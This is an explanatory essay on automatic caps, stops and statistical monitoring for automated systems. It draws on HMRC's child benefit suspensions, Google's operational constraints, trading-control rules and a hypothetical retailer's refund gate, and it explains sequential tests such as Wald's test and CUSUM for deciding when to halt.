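HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK's tax authority, also pays child benefit, which normally goes only to people living in the UK. In 2025, it suspended payments to thousands of families because travel records suggested they had moved abroad. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) gives a detailed account. HMRC told the auditors that its staff made each suspension, so the decisions weren't strictly automated. But the staff worked through a list produced by matching two datasets, and errors in the list had a common cause.

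The match compared benefit claims with Home Office records of air passengers and picked out people who seemed to have been away for 12 weeks or more. The records show who intended to fly, so someone who cancelled a trip could appear to have left the country, and someone who flew out and came home by ferry could appear never to have returned. The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit* describes a mother in Belfast who flew from the city to Italy and came back through Dublin. The UK does not check passports at the Irish land border, so the Home Office had no record of her return, and HMRC stopped her benefit.

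HMRC knew that travel data alone couldn't show where someone lived. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first checked the payroll tax system, PAYE, for signs that the person was still working in the UK, which removed 12% of the matches. When HMRC expanded the scheme in August 2025, it dropped this check. The government said in an answer published by UK Parliament (2025) that the purpose was "to streamline the process". HMRC told the National Audit Office that it dropped the check mainly because it was using temporary workers and thought the check too complicated for them.

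The match also covered the past five years instead of the past 12 months. Nobody had planned this change, and HMRC discovered it only after the expansion had begun. Some of the people affected were claiming for children born after the supposed absence.

HMRC opened between 219 and 431 cases a week until mid-September, then sped up, reaching 5,240 in the week beginning 20 October. In all, it suspended payments in 23,794 cases. By April 2026, it had confirmed that 38% of the claimants were ineligible. Another 59% were confirmed as eligible or cleared by a PAYE check, and the rest were unresolved. The 59% may be a little high, because HMRC later let people confirm by telephone, without documents, that they were eligible.

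A weekly cap would have suited this case because claimants had a month to send evidence, so results arrived slowly. HMRC opened 17,470 cases in the four weeks from 29 September, so it could suspend that many payments before learning how the first ones had turned out. A cap of 500 a week would have been high enough for the earlier pace and allowed only 2,000 cases in those four weeks. If 59% of those families were eligible, as was the case overall, about 1,200 eligible families would have lost payments instead of 10,300.

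However, HMRC had scaled up deliberately and would have raised the cap to do so. A cap of 500 would have helped only if someone had to examine the results of earlier cases before raising it.

HMRC also had no direct measure of how the scheme affected claimants. It tracked losses prevented and the number of ineligible claims instead. It did count telephone calls, and weekly calls rose from 4% of open cases in mid-September to 13% at the start of October. That looks like a warning in hindsight, but the share had also reached 10% in August, when there were few cases.

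HMRC recognised the problem in mid-October and stopped opening cases at the end of the month. It brought back a simpler version of the PAYE check and automatically reinstated 5,327 payments by mid-November. It also apologised, gave people four more weeks to reply and offered compensation. By April 2026 it had paid only £3,200 in compensation, to 51 people.

HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026 with a cap of 50 new cases a week, about 1% of the October peak. A separate team checked the handling of every case. HMRC raised the cap to 100 in the second half of April and says further increases will depend on results. It has also restored the initial PAYE check and now gives people at least a month to reply before it suspends payments. The time to reply probably protects eligible families more than the cap does, because even in the pilot, where experienced staff checked cases first, 39% of the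 families whose payments HMRC suspended turned out to be eligible.

### Google's five constraints

Perot and Schulman use two accidents to illustrate the need for Google's central service. In the first, an engineer tried to send a single rack of machines for disk erasure, but a faulty query sent every machine in Google's content delivery network, which keeps copies of material close to users. Users' requests slowed down, and staff spent two days cleaning up by hand. In the second, a script for retiring old network switches matched every device of a type still in use, because the data it relied on had changed. The devices kept working only because their retired status had not been sent to them.

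The causes differed, but in both accidents a program acted on far more machines than anyone intended. Google's service limits this with five kinds of rule, and each has an equivalent for refunds:

| Rule | Google's example | Possible refund version |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Retire at most 1% of load balancers an hour in each data centre | Pay at most £28,000 an hour |
| Concurrency limit | Have at most 5% of a data centre's content delivery machines rebooting at once | Have at most £50,000 sent but not yet confirmed |
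| Sanity check | Reboot a machine only if no virtual machines are running on it | Refund only an order that exists |
| Health check | Don't disrupt web search if its on-call engineer has had a recent emergency alert | Don't start a bulk refund during a payments incident |
| Automatic braking | Stop upgrading switches if recent upgrades broke some | Stop paying if recent refunds turned out to be duplicates |

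The rate limit is a period cap, which Google's engineers express as "at most 1% of TLBs per 1h per datacenter". At that rate, a faulty script would need about 100 hours to retire every load balancer in a data centre, so most would still be working in the morning if nobody noticed the fault overnight.

The words "per datacenter" matter as much as the percentage. Suppose a company has 10,000 machines spread evenly over 50 data centres. A company-wide cap of 1% an hour allows a faulty program to take 100 machines in an hour, which could be half of one data centre. A cap of 1% an hour in each data centre still allows 100 in total, but only two in any one place. For the retailer, a cap on each product or customer would spread the possible harm in the same way.

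A concurrency limit caps unfinished work instead of work per hour. If rebooted machines fail to come back, they stay in the count, and the software can't reboot other machines once the count reaches the limit. A rate limit would keep allowing a few more reboots each hour.

There is some evidence that limits like these reduce harm. Liu and colleagues report that after Google introduced its network system, the total length of outages caused by management operations fell by 82% over five years, adjusted for the number of networks. Google's own engineers designed the system and wrote the paper. The paper compares earlier years with later ones, so other improvements may have contributed. The system also includes health checks and automatic reversals, so the paper doesn't show how much the caps achieved by themselves.

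### Contactless cards

UK rules once capped contactless payments at £100 each and required a PIN after £300 or five payments without one. Banks could set lower limits, according to the FCA's *Contactless Payment Limits* (2025). The law firm Lewis Silkin explains in *FCA consults on removing contactless payment limit* (2025) that the count restarts whenever the customer uses a PIN.

With only the £100 limit, a thief could keep making £99 payments until someone cancelled the card. The £300 total caps the loss, but a bank that uses the five-payment rule instead can lose up to £500. The average contactless payment is just under £18, according to the consumer group Which?, so five come to about £90. An honest customer is therefore likely to reach the five-payment limit long before spending £300.

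Since the rules changed in March 2026, firms can skip the PIN whenever they reasonably judge a payment to be low risk (A&O Shearman, *UK FCA updates guidance in Payment Services and Electronic Money Approach Document*, 2026). They may still limit the size, running total or number of payments, but they don't have to.

None of the 13 card providers that Which? contacted had immediate plans to raise or remove the £100 contactless limit. UK Finance says payment terminals and industry rules would also have to change before people could make larger contactless payments by card.

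The old rule set a known limit on what a thief could spend with one card. The new one relies on each firm to keep its overall fraud rate low, but a low average can still include some large individual losses. That may be acceptable, because fraud came to only 1.2p per £100 of contactless spending in the first half of 2025. Banks also have to reimburse nearly all of it, so they have a reason to keep their own limits.

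### Painkiller pumps

After surgery, some patients control their own pain relief by pressing a button on a pump that delivers an opioid. UCSF's *Patient-Controlled Analgesia (PCA)* lists the pump's settings, including the dose per press, a *lockout interval* during which further presses do nothing, and an hourly maximum. The medical reference site FPnotebook gives example settings for a typical 30-year-old of 1 mg of morphine per press, a six-minute lockout and an hourly maximum of 10 mg.

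The hourly maximum matters when the patient also receives the drug from another source. A six-minute lockout already limits the patient to ten doses an hour, or 10 mg, but the example includes an optional background flow of 1 mg an hour, which would bring the total to 11 mg. UCSF's hourly maximum counts the patient's doses, the background flow and any extra doses from staff together, so it would block the excess.

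The maximum also guards against a mistake in another setting. If a nurse entered a lockout of one minute instead of six, the patient could request 60 doses an hour but would still receive no more than 10 mg. According to StatPearls, pumps can also have a four-hour limit. A limit of 30 mg, for instance, would allow 10 mg in one hour but not in each of four consecutive hours, much as the retailer's daily cap restricts repeated heavy hours.

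*A preliminary assessment of vital-signs-integrated patient-assisted intravenous opioid analgesia (VPIA)* explains that the lockout gives each dose time to work before the next. If the lockout is too long, the pump relieves less pain. The pump in that study automatically pauses when the patient's oxygen level or pulse crosses a safety threshold, then restarts with a longer lockout. HMRC's first expansion had nothing comparable and opened thousands of new cases before the effects of earlier ones were clear.

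Pump limits work only if someone enters them correctly. *Safety of Patient-Controlled Analgesia After Surgery in Children And Adolescents* cites a study of 82,698 young surgical patients, 0.19% of whom experienced a pump-related error, most often a programming mistake. About 63% of those affected had an adverse outcome, such as nausea or inadequate pain relief. If a nurse enters the wrong drug concentration, the pump miscalculates how many milligrams it delivers, which makes all its limits wrong.

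No one knows the ideal doses, lockouts or cumulative maximums. ANZCA's *Acute Pain Management*, an evidence review by the Australian and New Zealand anaesthetists' college, finds that these vary enormously between studies. Hospitals still set limits because an approximate limit is safer than none.

### When demand really does surge

Caps can block the business an organisation most wants to do. Suppose returns double in January and the retailer owes 1,000 genuine refunds an hour. Payments reach the £28,000 cap after 42 minutes, as they do with the double payment, and the software then holds back 300 valid refunds each hour. Google's network engineers have had the same problem. Liu and colleagues warn that strict rate limits can create "a logjam of business critical network updates".

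If the retailer expects the surge, it can raise the cap beforehand. Google's constraint service lets engineers override a limit, for example to install an urgent security fix faster than usual. Perot and Schulman explain that each override has a maximum duration and expires automatically. This is useful because a temporary change can otherwise outlast the emergency that justified it, as Citigroup's pandemic threshold did.

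For unexpected surges, the retailer can cap the number of payments per approved claim. That number stays at one when a genuine surge doubles the claims, but the double payment raises it to two, so the cap would catch the fault without holding back January's customers. The retailer can also cap the share of claims refused. The software normally refuses about 5% of claims and would still refuse about 5% if claims doubled, but the fault raises the share to 14%.

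A ratio would not catch fraudsters who submit thousands of false claims that the software approves, because claims and payments would rise together. The retailer therefore still needs a cap on the total, though it can set this cap higher if the ratio catches the duplicates. Liu and colleagues similarly adjust the limits for each type of operation. Hardware repairs happen about every 35 minutes in each network, whereas capacity changes happen every few months, so a single limit would suit neither.

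Some genuine surges will still reach a cap at 3 a.m., and customers will have to wait. Delaying a £40 refund by a few hours is acceptable if it limits a fault that could cost hundreds of thousands of pounds. A similar delay would do much more harm to a patient in pain or a family relying on child benefit, so those systems need a person available to respond when a cap takes effect.

During the January surge, the cap would hold back 300 refunds an hour, and a clerk can handle only 60 a day. But a manager could look up 30 of the held refunds, confirm that each is for a different order and hasn't already been paid, and raise the cap until midnight.

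## Stops that act without a person

A stop *latches*, meaning it stays in force until an authorised person restarts the system, whereas a cap on refunds resets when its period ends. A household circuit breaker also latches. After it trips, the power stays off until someone pushes the switch back, even if the faulty kettle is already unplugged.

In the double payment that began at midnight, an hourly cap that kept resetting let the loss reach £260,000 by early evening. If the first breach, at 12:42 a.m., had triggered a stop, the loss would have stayed at £14,000 whether a manager looked at 8 a.m. or nobody looked until noon. With such a stop, the time people take to notice and decide no longer affects the loss, which depends only on how long the fault takes to meet the stop condition and how long the software takes to halt.

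The stop also holds back valid refunds, about 3,650 by 8 a.m., so the retailer wants conditions that rarely trigger it when nothing is wrong. The retailer has to store the stop where it will survive a reboot. Many servers restart a crashed program automatically, which would erase a stop held only in that program's memory.

### What can trigger a stop

The refund system could use seven kinds of stopping condition. In this table, the £600 per-case limit always applies, and the last column shows the harm done by the time the condition triggers.

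| Condition | Trigger | Fault it stops | Harm by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhausted allowance | £28,000 paid in the last 60 minutes | Double payment | £8,000 |
| Repeated execution | Three claims paid twice within ten minutes | Double payment | £120 |
| Output doesn't match input | Payments exceed approved claims by £500 | Double payment, hundredfold error | £500 |
| Burst of referrals | Five refunds over £600 within ten minutes | Hundredfold error | £220 |
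| Stale or empty input | No new order file from a warehouse for 24 hours | Some wrongful refusals | Depends on the gap |
| Harm reported downstream | 60 disputed refusals in 24 hours | Wrongful refusals | £54,000 |
| Missing heartbeat | No renewed permission to run for 60 seconds | Failure of the monitoring | Depends on the fault |

An *exhausted allowance* is a period cap that latches. It works whatever caused the fault, because it depends only on the money paid. It misses the hundredfold error, because the per-case limit keeps the hourly total at its usual £20,000. It also misses wrongful refusals unless refusals have their own allowance. An allowance of 50 refusals in any 60 minutes would run out half an hour into that fault, after the software had wrongly refused 25 customers.

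A *repeated-execution* condition counts how often the system repeats an action. During the double payment, a duplicate goes out about every seven seconds, so the third goes out within half a minute. The software could also hold each duplicate, which would prevent any loss. The stop would still be useful, because a program that generates duplicate payments for everyone may have other faults.

It can be difficult to decide what counts as a duplicate. When the SEC proposed that brokers block duplicate orders, some objected that brokers might reject genuine repeat orders. The SEC replied in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (Federal Register, 2010) that brokers should consider each customer's type and trading history. The retailer faces a similar problem when a customer returns two identical kettles, which it can solve by counting payments per item. The condition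 still misses duplicates when a program gives each one a new claim number.

Comparing outputs with inputs catches a wider range of faults. Knight Capital had no such check, and its router made about 19,000 trades for each customer order it received. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* lists the missing comparison among the failings the regulator identified. In its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), ESMA now expects firms to add up the small orders sent for each large one and check that the total doesn't exceed it, so that a looping algorithm can't keep trading.

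The retailer can compare the money paid with the value of the claims approved. It should count only payments above approvals, so that a claim awaiting payment doesn't trigger the stop. Both the double payment and the hundredfold error push payments £500 above approvals in about 90 seconds. But the comparison can miss a fault that affects both sides. If amounts arrive in pence and the payment program reads them as pounds, both records may show 4,000 and match. The comparison also misses wrongful refusals, because nothing was approved or paid.

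A duplication in the link to the bank would not appear in the retailer's records. To catch it, the retailer has to compare its records with the bank's, and if the bank's records arrive two hours late, the loss will already be £40,000. The European Commission's trading regulation requires firms to reconcile their logs with outside records, in real time if the other party supplies its records in real time.

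A *burst of referrals* reveals the fault when a per-case limit keeps it from showing in the total. The hundredfold error sends a claim to the clerks every eight seconds, instead of the usual one every two hours. A stop could trigger when several refunds over £600 arrive within ten minutes. If large refunds arrive independently, three would come that close together by chance about once every 25 days, and five less than once a century. Waiting for the fifth instead of the third costs the retailer only about £90 more during the fault. But a recall of washing machines could bring in many large refunds at once and trigger the stop. It would also miss any fault that keeps amounts below the limit.

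*Stale or empty input* can cause wrong decisions even when the software works correctly. Suppose one of the retailer's ten warehouses sends an empty order file. The software finds no record of that warehouse's orders and refuses the refunds, which would explain why one valid claim in ten fails. A check on each file would detect the empty one before the software used it. A check on the combined number of orders might not, because orders could also fall 10% on a quiet day. Neither check would detect wrong data in a file that is recent and complete.

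Instead of stopping, a system can use a fallback. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) lists among effective practices a process for replacing missing reference data, such as using the last sale price when the current quote is unavailable. This keeps the business running, but the substitute may be out of date, so the retailer should set a maximum age for it as well.

*Harm reported downstream* means complaints, returned payments or failures in other systems. Google's automatic braking works this way. Suppose that customers normally dispute 30 refusals a day, and that one in five wrongly refused customers disputes the refusal a day later. Disputes reach 60 after about 27 hours, when the software has wrongly refused 1,350 claims. The allowance for refusals would stop the software much sooner, but complaints can reveal a fault that it misses, such as software that refuses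 the usual number of claims but picks the wrong ones. Complaints are little help in detecting the double payment, because few customers complain about being paid twice.

The last condition detects a failure in the controls themselves. An ordinary alarm sends a message when something goes wrong, so if no message arrives, either all is well or the alarm is broken. A *heartbeat* is a regular signal sent while all is well, and the system stops if the signal no longer arrives. The refund system may run only while it holds a 60-second permit, which a separate monitor renews every 20 seconds. The system can miss one renewal and keep running, but if the monitor crashes, the permit expires and payments stop.

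The right lifetime for the permit depends on how much harm a fault could do before it expires. In 60 seconds, the hundredfold error costs £330 with the per-case limit and £33,000 without it. The heartbeat's value also depends on what the monitor checks before renewing the permit. If the monitor renews it on a timer without checking anything, a renewal is evidence that the timer works but not that the decisions are sound.

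### Where to put the stop

A stopping condition is useless if payments can bypass it. The retailer can prevent this with a *gate*, a small separate program that sends the refunds to the bank. The refund software can submit payment requests to the gate but can't pay anyone itself.

The gate belongs at the last point before the money leaves, because it can't catch a fault in any program that runs after it. US brokers must apply their controls immediately before an order goes to an exchange, as the Federal Register notice explains. Some had asked whether they could let a bad order through and cancel it at once. The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) rejects this because the order might execute before it is cancelled.

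A gate that is separate from the refund software still works when that software has crashed or is itself at fault. ESMA instead recommends that trading firms code hard limits into the algorithm where possible, so that it can't generate an excessive order. A limit there is harder for a trader to change, but a fault in the algorithm's arithmetic could also disable it. The retailer can have a limit in both places, provided that the one in the gate would work on its own.

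The gate also needs its own count of the payments it sends. During the double payment, the refund software may record each refund once and report a normal £20,000 an hour. A gate that relied on that report would not detect the error, but its own count would show £40,000.

Separate credentials prevent the refund software from going around the gate. Only the gate should hold the password or digital key that the bank accepts, and the refund software should have no permission to raise a cap or clear a stop. Similarly, the Code of Federal Regulations requires US brokers to keep "direct and exclusive control" of their financial limits. A customer can't set its own limit, and SEC staff say even an affiliated broker can't control the limits on its own trading. FINRA has nevertheless found brokers that let an exchange set their thresholds without involving them.

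Finally, the gate has to *fail closed*, which means it refuses further payments when the limit or its monitoring isn't working. For example, if the gate can't read its running total, it holds the refund. Paying refunds until the counter recovers would remove the protection during the kind of technical trouble that causes faults.

How a system should fail closed depends on who would be harmed. When the gate fails, the retailer's software should send claims to clerks instead of refusing them. For a benefits agency, failing closed means continuing existing payments and letting no new suspensions take effect. In trading, an abrupt halt can leave a firm with half-finished trades, so the European Commission requires firms to be able to shut a system down without disrupting the market.

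### One refund, step by step

The gate can apply the faster checks to each refund as follows:

1. The refund software sends the gate a claim number and an amount.
2. If the gate has already paid that claim, it holds the payment. The third such attempt within ten minutes triggers a stop.
3. If the amount is over £600, the gate refers the claim to a clerk. The fifth referral within ten minutes triggers a stop.
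4. In one uninterrupted step, the gate confirms that no stop is in force and that its permit is valid, then adds the amount to the total for the last 60 minutes. If the permit has expired or the total would pass £28,000, the gate triggers a stop and holds the refund.
5. The gate sends the payment to the bank with a reference that belongs to that claim alone.
6. The gate records the bank's reply.

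If a check fails to return an answer, the gate holds the refund. The monitor compares payments with approvals, checks the age of the order files and counts disputed refusals. If any of these meets its stop condition, the monitor triggers the stop itself. The expiring permit covers the case where the monitor has failed.

The gate checks for a stop in step 4, just before payment, because another refund may have triggered one since step 1. Checking and reserving the allowance in a single step prevents two servers from each using the last of it.

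When a stop takes effect, some refunds will already be under way, and the right treatment depends on how far each has gone:

- The gate holds any refund that it hasn't sent.
- If the bank still allows cancellation, the gate tries to cancel.
- If the payment is final, the gate lists it for staff to check and, if necessary, recover.
- If the bank hasn't replied, the gate asks about the payment by its reference and doesn't send it again.

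Refunds under way don't push the loss above the allowance, because the gate counted them when it committed to paying.

### The US market access rule

To catch mistakes, one part of the US rule on market access covers orders that have an unreasonable price or size or look like duplicates, according to the Code of Federal Regulations. The Federal Register notice gives the example of someone who means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 but enters 2 shares at $2,000. Both orders are worth $4,000, so a limit on value that allows the intended order would also allow the mistake, but a check against the market price would reject it.

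The rule lets brokers check each order by itself or look at several over a short period. Looking at several matters when a fault produces many orders that each look ordinary. Knight's trades averaged about 100 shares, so hardly any sensible check on single orders would have stopped them. The SEC also said that the controls should be designed to detect malfunctions and prevent the orders they cause. That would be difficult without looking at several orders together, even though the word "or" could suggest that a broker may use either method alone.

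Another part of the rule sets thresholds for total exposure. One commenter wanted brokers to count only completed trades towards these thresholds, but the SEC insisted that they count each order when they enter it, because exposure can build up very quickly. However, for strategies in which most orders never lead to a trade, a broker may count orders at less than full value, based on how likely they are to execute, if it keeps checking that its estimates are accurate.

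Brokers may also divide a threshold between exchanges. If a customer has a limit of $1 million and access to five exchanges, the broker can allow $200,000 at each. It can't then move unused allowance from one exchange to another, because each control is separate and has to work as if the customer had used the full allowance everywhere else.

The text does not explicitly require a stop. A broker must reject the excessive order, but the system that produced it may keep running. A threshold with no reset can have much the same effect as a stop, since it blocks further orders that would exceed it until someone raises it. SEC staff allow brokers to raise a threshold if the circumstances justify it and they record their reasons. But a daily threshold resets overnight even if no one has investigated. According to WilmerHale, the SEC faulted Knight for having no controls to halt a system in response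 to the system's own aberrant behaviour, so a broker would be unwise to rely on rejections alone.

The rule also lets brokers set their own thresholds, but they must be ready to show why they chose them and how they meaningfully limit exposure. This flexibility makes sense because firms differ so much, but it allows weak limits. FINRA reports that some brokers set thresholds that were unreasonable for their business, excluded certain types of order from their price controls or didn't make sure that temporary increases were reversed. Others relied on several separate control systems and never considered the combined total.

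### The EU trading regulation

The EU's regulation describes the mechanisms in more detail. Besides a maximum value for each order, firms need:

- price collars, which block orders outside a set price range
- a maximum volume, or number of units, for each order
- a limit on messages, which include new orders, changes and cancellations.

A value limit can fail when a price is missing, as when the −1 on the Citigroup trader's screen corrupted the total. A volume limit needs no price because it only counts units, but a reasonable number of units for a cheap share may be far too many for an expensive one. A message limit catches a program that submits and cancels orders in a loop, which triggers neither of the other limits because no trade is completed.

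The regulation's only explicit automatic stop is the *execution throttle*, which switches a system off after a set number of repeated executions. The regulation doesn't specify the number, so a firm could set it too high for the throttle to be useful.

ESMA also accepts that a firm may leave out a throttle if it can justify doing so because its strategy isn't designed to repeat. This is a weak reason for an exemption, because software designed to repeat an action usually has an end point, and the danger lies in unintended repetition. ESMA's check on the total of the small orders would catch some unintended loops, but only where there is a larger order to compare them with.

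The regulation's kill function needs a person to use it, but its design is helpful for automatic stops too. The European Commission specifies that firms must be able to identify the algorithm, trader or client behind every order, which lets them cancel one group of orders and leave the rest. If the refund system tagged each payment with the rule that approved it, a stop could apply to one faulty rule instead of the whole business. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) allows a combination of switches and procedures, so the firm doesn't need a single program connected to everything.

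### What regulators have found

A flash crash in the Nordic markets in 2022 led to the ESMA briefing. National regulators across the EU examined firms' controls in 2024. Most firms had built automatic checks into their trading, but their practices were "often divergent and not always robust". The briefing is non-binding guidance.

Much of ESMA's guidance concerns limits that staff can get around. A block that a trader or trading desk can override doesn't count as a hard block, and traders shouldn't be able to avoid one by splitting an order, as Citigroup's staff did in 2018. Changing a hard limit should involve the risk and compliance departments. When several soft warnings occur together, ESMA wants monitoring staff to be alerted. An alert doesn't stop the system, so it wouldn't be enough for a refund system that runs all night.

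The UK kept the same regulation after leaving the EU, and its regulator reached a more favourable conclusion. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten firms and found that all had adequate automatic checks on orders. Many ran the checks on an internal server, so an order that breached a limit couldn't leave the firm. The weaknesses were mostly in the people and paperwork around the controls. Some firms hadn't clearly defined who was responsible for the controls, and some compliance staff had a weak understanding of how they worked. According to the FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the regulator obtained formal attestations from two firms to make sure they made progress.

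The two findings are compatible, since ten firms in one country could easily be better than the EU average. The FCA relied on the firms' own assessments, supporting documents, a data request and meetings, and its review does not describe the regulator deliberately triggering any control. Neither regulator reported how many faults automatic stops had caught or how much money they had saved. The evidence is therefore better on whether firms have these controls than on how well they work.

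Firms can learn more by testing the controls directly. ESMA expects them to do so before first use, after a major change and after any incident suggesting that a control may have failed. It also wants firms to record how often each control triggers. FINRA recommends confirming that hard blocks act when an order reaches the limit. The retailer could submit a false £700 claim every month to see whether a clerk receives it, then switch off the monitor and time how long payments take to stop. If a control has never triggered, only a test can show whether it is well set, set far too high or disconnected.

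### Fixed conditions and new faults

People often object that stopping conditions are designed around past accidents, while the next fault will be new. This objection is strong against conditions that test for a specific cause. A check for empty order files won't detect a file in the wrong currency, and however many such checks the retailer adds, there will be causes nobody has imagined.

It is weaker against conditions based on a relationship that should always hold. For example, the retailer shouldn't pay out more than it has approved or pay the same claim twice. A bug, a typing error or a thief inside the company could break those rules, and the stop would act even if nobody had predicted how that would happen.

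A system could instead learn its limits from normal activity and stop when activity departs from it. In a volatile market, a fixed price range would soon block legitimate orders. ESMA considers it good practice, where feasible, for firms to measure how their orders affect the market during the day and update their limits accordingly.

An adaptive limit can adjust to the fault it is meant to catch. Suppose the retailer stops payments when a day's total is 40% above the average of the previous 30 days, and fraud makes the total grow by 1% a day. Each day's total is then only about 16% above that average, so payments never stop. After 90 days the retailer is paying £49,000 an hour instead of £20,000. A fixed cap of £520,000 a day would have stopped payments on the ninth day. An adaptive limit therefore needs a fixed maximum above it that only a person can raise.

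The objection does hold for the slow drift described earlier, in which 25 approvals an hour are wrong instead of five. Payments match approvals, no claim is paid twice, and the amounts are ordinary. The order files are up to date, the monitor is working, and the fraudsters don't complain. All seven conditions measure something the system already records, and the system records each of these refunds as correct. Someone has to re-examine a sample of approved claims to find the errors, and the number found can then be another stopping condition.

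## Using audited samples to decide when to stop

To look for the slow drift, the retailer can *audit* some of its refunds, meaning a clerk re-examines a finished claim from the beginning and records whether the refund was right. Suppose clerks audit a random 10 of the 500 refunds each hour. If an audit takes as long as an approval, the 240 audits a day will occupy four clerks.

The retailer can learn very little from ten audits. The clerks find about one error every ten hours at the usual error rate of 1%, and about one every two hours at the 5% rate in the slow drift. A single error at 3 p.m. could occur at either rate, so the retailer has to combine evidence from many hours and decide in advance how much is enough to stop the system.

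### Testing every hour

A significance test calculates how often chance alone would produce results at least as bad as those observed. Suppose the system stops whenever an hour's ten audits include two or more errors. At a 1% error rate, that happens by chance in only 0.43% of hours, so in a single test it would be strong evidence that something was wrong. But the retailer runs 24 tests a day, so the chance of at least one *false stop*, a stop triggered when nothing is wrong, is about 10% in the first day and 95% in the first 30 days.

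Pooling all the audits so far doesn't solve the problem, because each new look at the data is another opportunity to get a bad result by chance. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) explains that an ordinary test requires a sample size fixed in advance, so checking the results early invalidates the test.

In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) measured the effect on a system that monitors an AI model used to grade other models' answers. One method repeated an ordinary test at the 5% level on recent data whenever a new grade arrived. It raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed, and in 67% with a second dataset. Li calls this method the industry's default.

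### A running score

In the 1940s, statisticians developed a test for manufacturing quality control that allows checking the results after every observation. Wald (1945) set out the theory in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. For the refund system, the test compares how well error rates of 1% and 5% explain the audit results.

An error is five times as likely under the second explanation (0.05 ÷ 0.01). A correct refund is slightly less likely, by a factor of 0.96 (0.95 ÷ 0.99). Multiplying these factors together over all the audits gives the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how much better the 5% explanation predicts the whole record. Taking natural logarithms turns the multiplication into a running score:

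- each error adds ln(0.05 ÷ 0.01) = 1.609
- each correct refund subtracts 0.041, because ln(0.95 ÷ 0.99) = −0.041.

The score starts at zero, and the system stops if the score reaches 6.91, the natural logarithm of 1,000. Five errors in the first 32 audits would be just enough to stop it.

At this threshold, the chance of ever stopping falsely is at most 1 in 1,000. To see why, imagine a gambler who starts with £1 and multiplies it by 5 after each error and by 0.96 after each correct refund. If the true error rate is 1%, the average multiplier is:

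0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × (0.95 ÷ 0.99) = 0.05 + 0.95 = 1

The game is fair, so the gambler can't end with more than £1 on average, whatever rule they use for quitting. If they had more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching £1,000, they could quit on reaching it and average more than £1. So their chance of reaching £1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000 however long the audits continue, provided each audited refund has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, whatever the earlier audits found.

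If the error rate is 5% from the beginning, the score rises by an average of 0.0413 per audit. It reaches 6.91 after about 167 audits, or 17 hours.

### Faults that start late

The test is much slower when the system works well for a while and then develops a fault. At a 1% error rate, the score falls by an average of 0.0247 per audit, or about 6 a day. After 30 good days it stands at about −178. If the rate then rises to 5%, the score takes nearly 4,500 audits, or almost 19 days, to reach the threshold. The fault costs about £360,000 in that time.

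E. S. Page's CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), published in 1954, corrects this by resetting the score to zero whenever it would fall below zero. A good record therefore can't push the score so low that a later fault takes longer to detect.

The disadvantage is that each reset creates another opportunity for a false stop. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) contrasts tests like Wald's, which limit the probability of ever stopping falsely, with methods for detecting a change, which usually guarantee only a minimum average time until a false stop. Those methods may be certain to stop falsely eventually.

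In *E-detectors*, Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) show how to choose a threshold that guarantees a minimum for that average. With a threshold of 6.91, CUSUM runs for at least 1,000 audits on average, or about four days, before a false stop. The true average is often much longer. If refund errors are independent and occur at exactly 1%, it is more than 40,000 audits, or over five months.

To guarantee at most about one false stop a year, the retailer sets the threshold at 11.4, the natural logarithm of the 87,600 audits it makes in a year. Even if the average is acceptable, the risk of a false stop could be high in the first few weeks, but Ramdas shows that detectors of this type limit that risk too. If the guaranteed average is b audits before a false stop, the chance of one within the first t audits is at most t/b, so the chance in the first 30 days is at most 8%.

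Shin and colleagues applied the same approach to the points margin in each game played by a basketball team, the Cleveland Cavaliers, using a threshold of ln(1,000). This threshold guaranteed an average of at least 1,000 games, or more than ten seasons, before a false alarm. The method detected the team's improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James rejoined.

*Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) lists two measures for judging methods like these, the average time to a false alarm and the average delay in detecting a real change. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, proposed simple rules that come close to the best possible balance between the two when false alarms are very rare. Shin and colleagues explain that later work showed CUSUM has the shortest worst-case average delay of any method with the same average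 time to a false alarm, but only if the error rates before and after the change are both known.

### What the delay costs

At a threshold of 6.91, CUSUM detects a 5% error rate after about 167 audits (17 hours). It detects a total failure, in which every refund is wrong, after 5 audits (30 minutes). Raising the threshold to 11.4 increases these times to about 28 hours for a 5% error rate and 48 minutes for a total failure. The figures for partial failures ignore *overshoot*, the amount by which the last error carries the score past the threshold. At a 5% error rate, overshoot could add as much as four hours.

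The next table uses the higher threshold and counts only losses above the usual 1% of errors, at £40 per wrong refund.

| Refunds that are wrong | Audits needed | Time | Loss by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 276 | 28 hours | £22,000 |
| 10% | 92 | 9 hours | £17,000 |
| 20% | 39 | 4 hours | £15,000 |
| 100% | 8 | 48 minutes | £16,000 |

The losses are similar because a more serious fault does more harm per hour but also produces evidence faster. All exceed the £10,000 the retailer will accept. To detect the 5% rate within the 12½ hours that this limit allows, the retailer would need 22 audits an hour and about nine clerks.

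The losses also stay similar only if a wrong refund costs £40. With the hundredfold error and no other protection, the retailer would lose almost £1.6 million in 48 minutes. A stop at £28,000 in any 60 minutes would keep that loss to £28,000 or less. The retailer therefore needs caps to limit the loss while evidence accumulates, and audits to find errors that stay under the caps.

### Errors that rise slowly

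Suppose the share of wrong refunds rises steadily from 1% to 5% over 30 days instead of jumping overnight. While the share is below about 2.5%, the CUSUM score falls on average, because correct refunds subtract more from it than wrong ones add. The share doesn't pass 2.5% until day 11, and the score typically reaches 11.4 around day 18, by which time the retailer has lost about £100,000.

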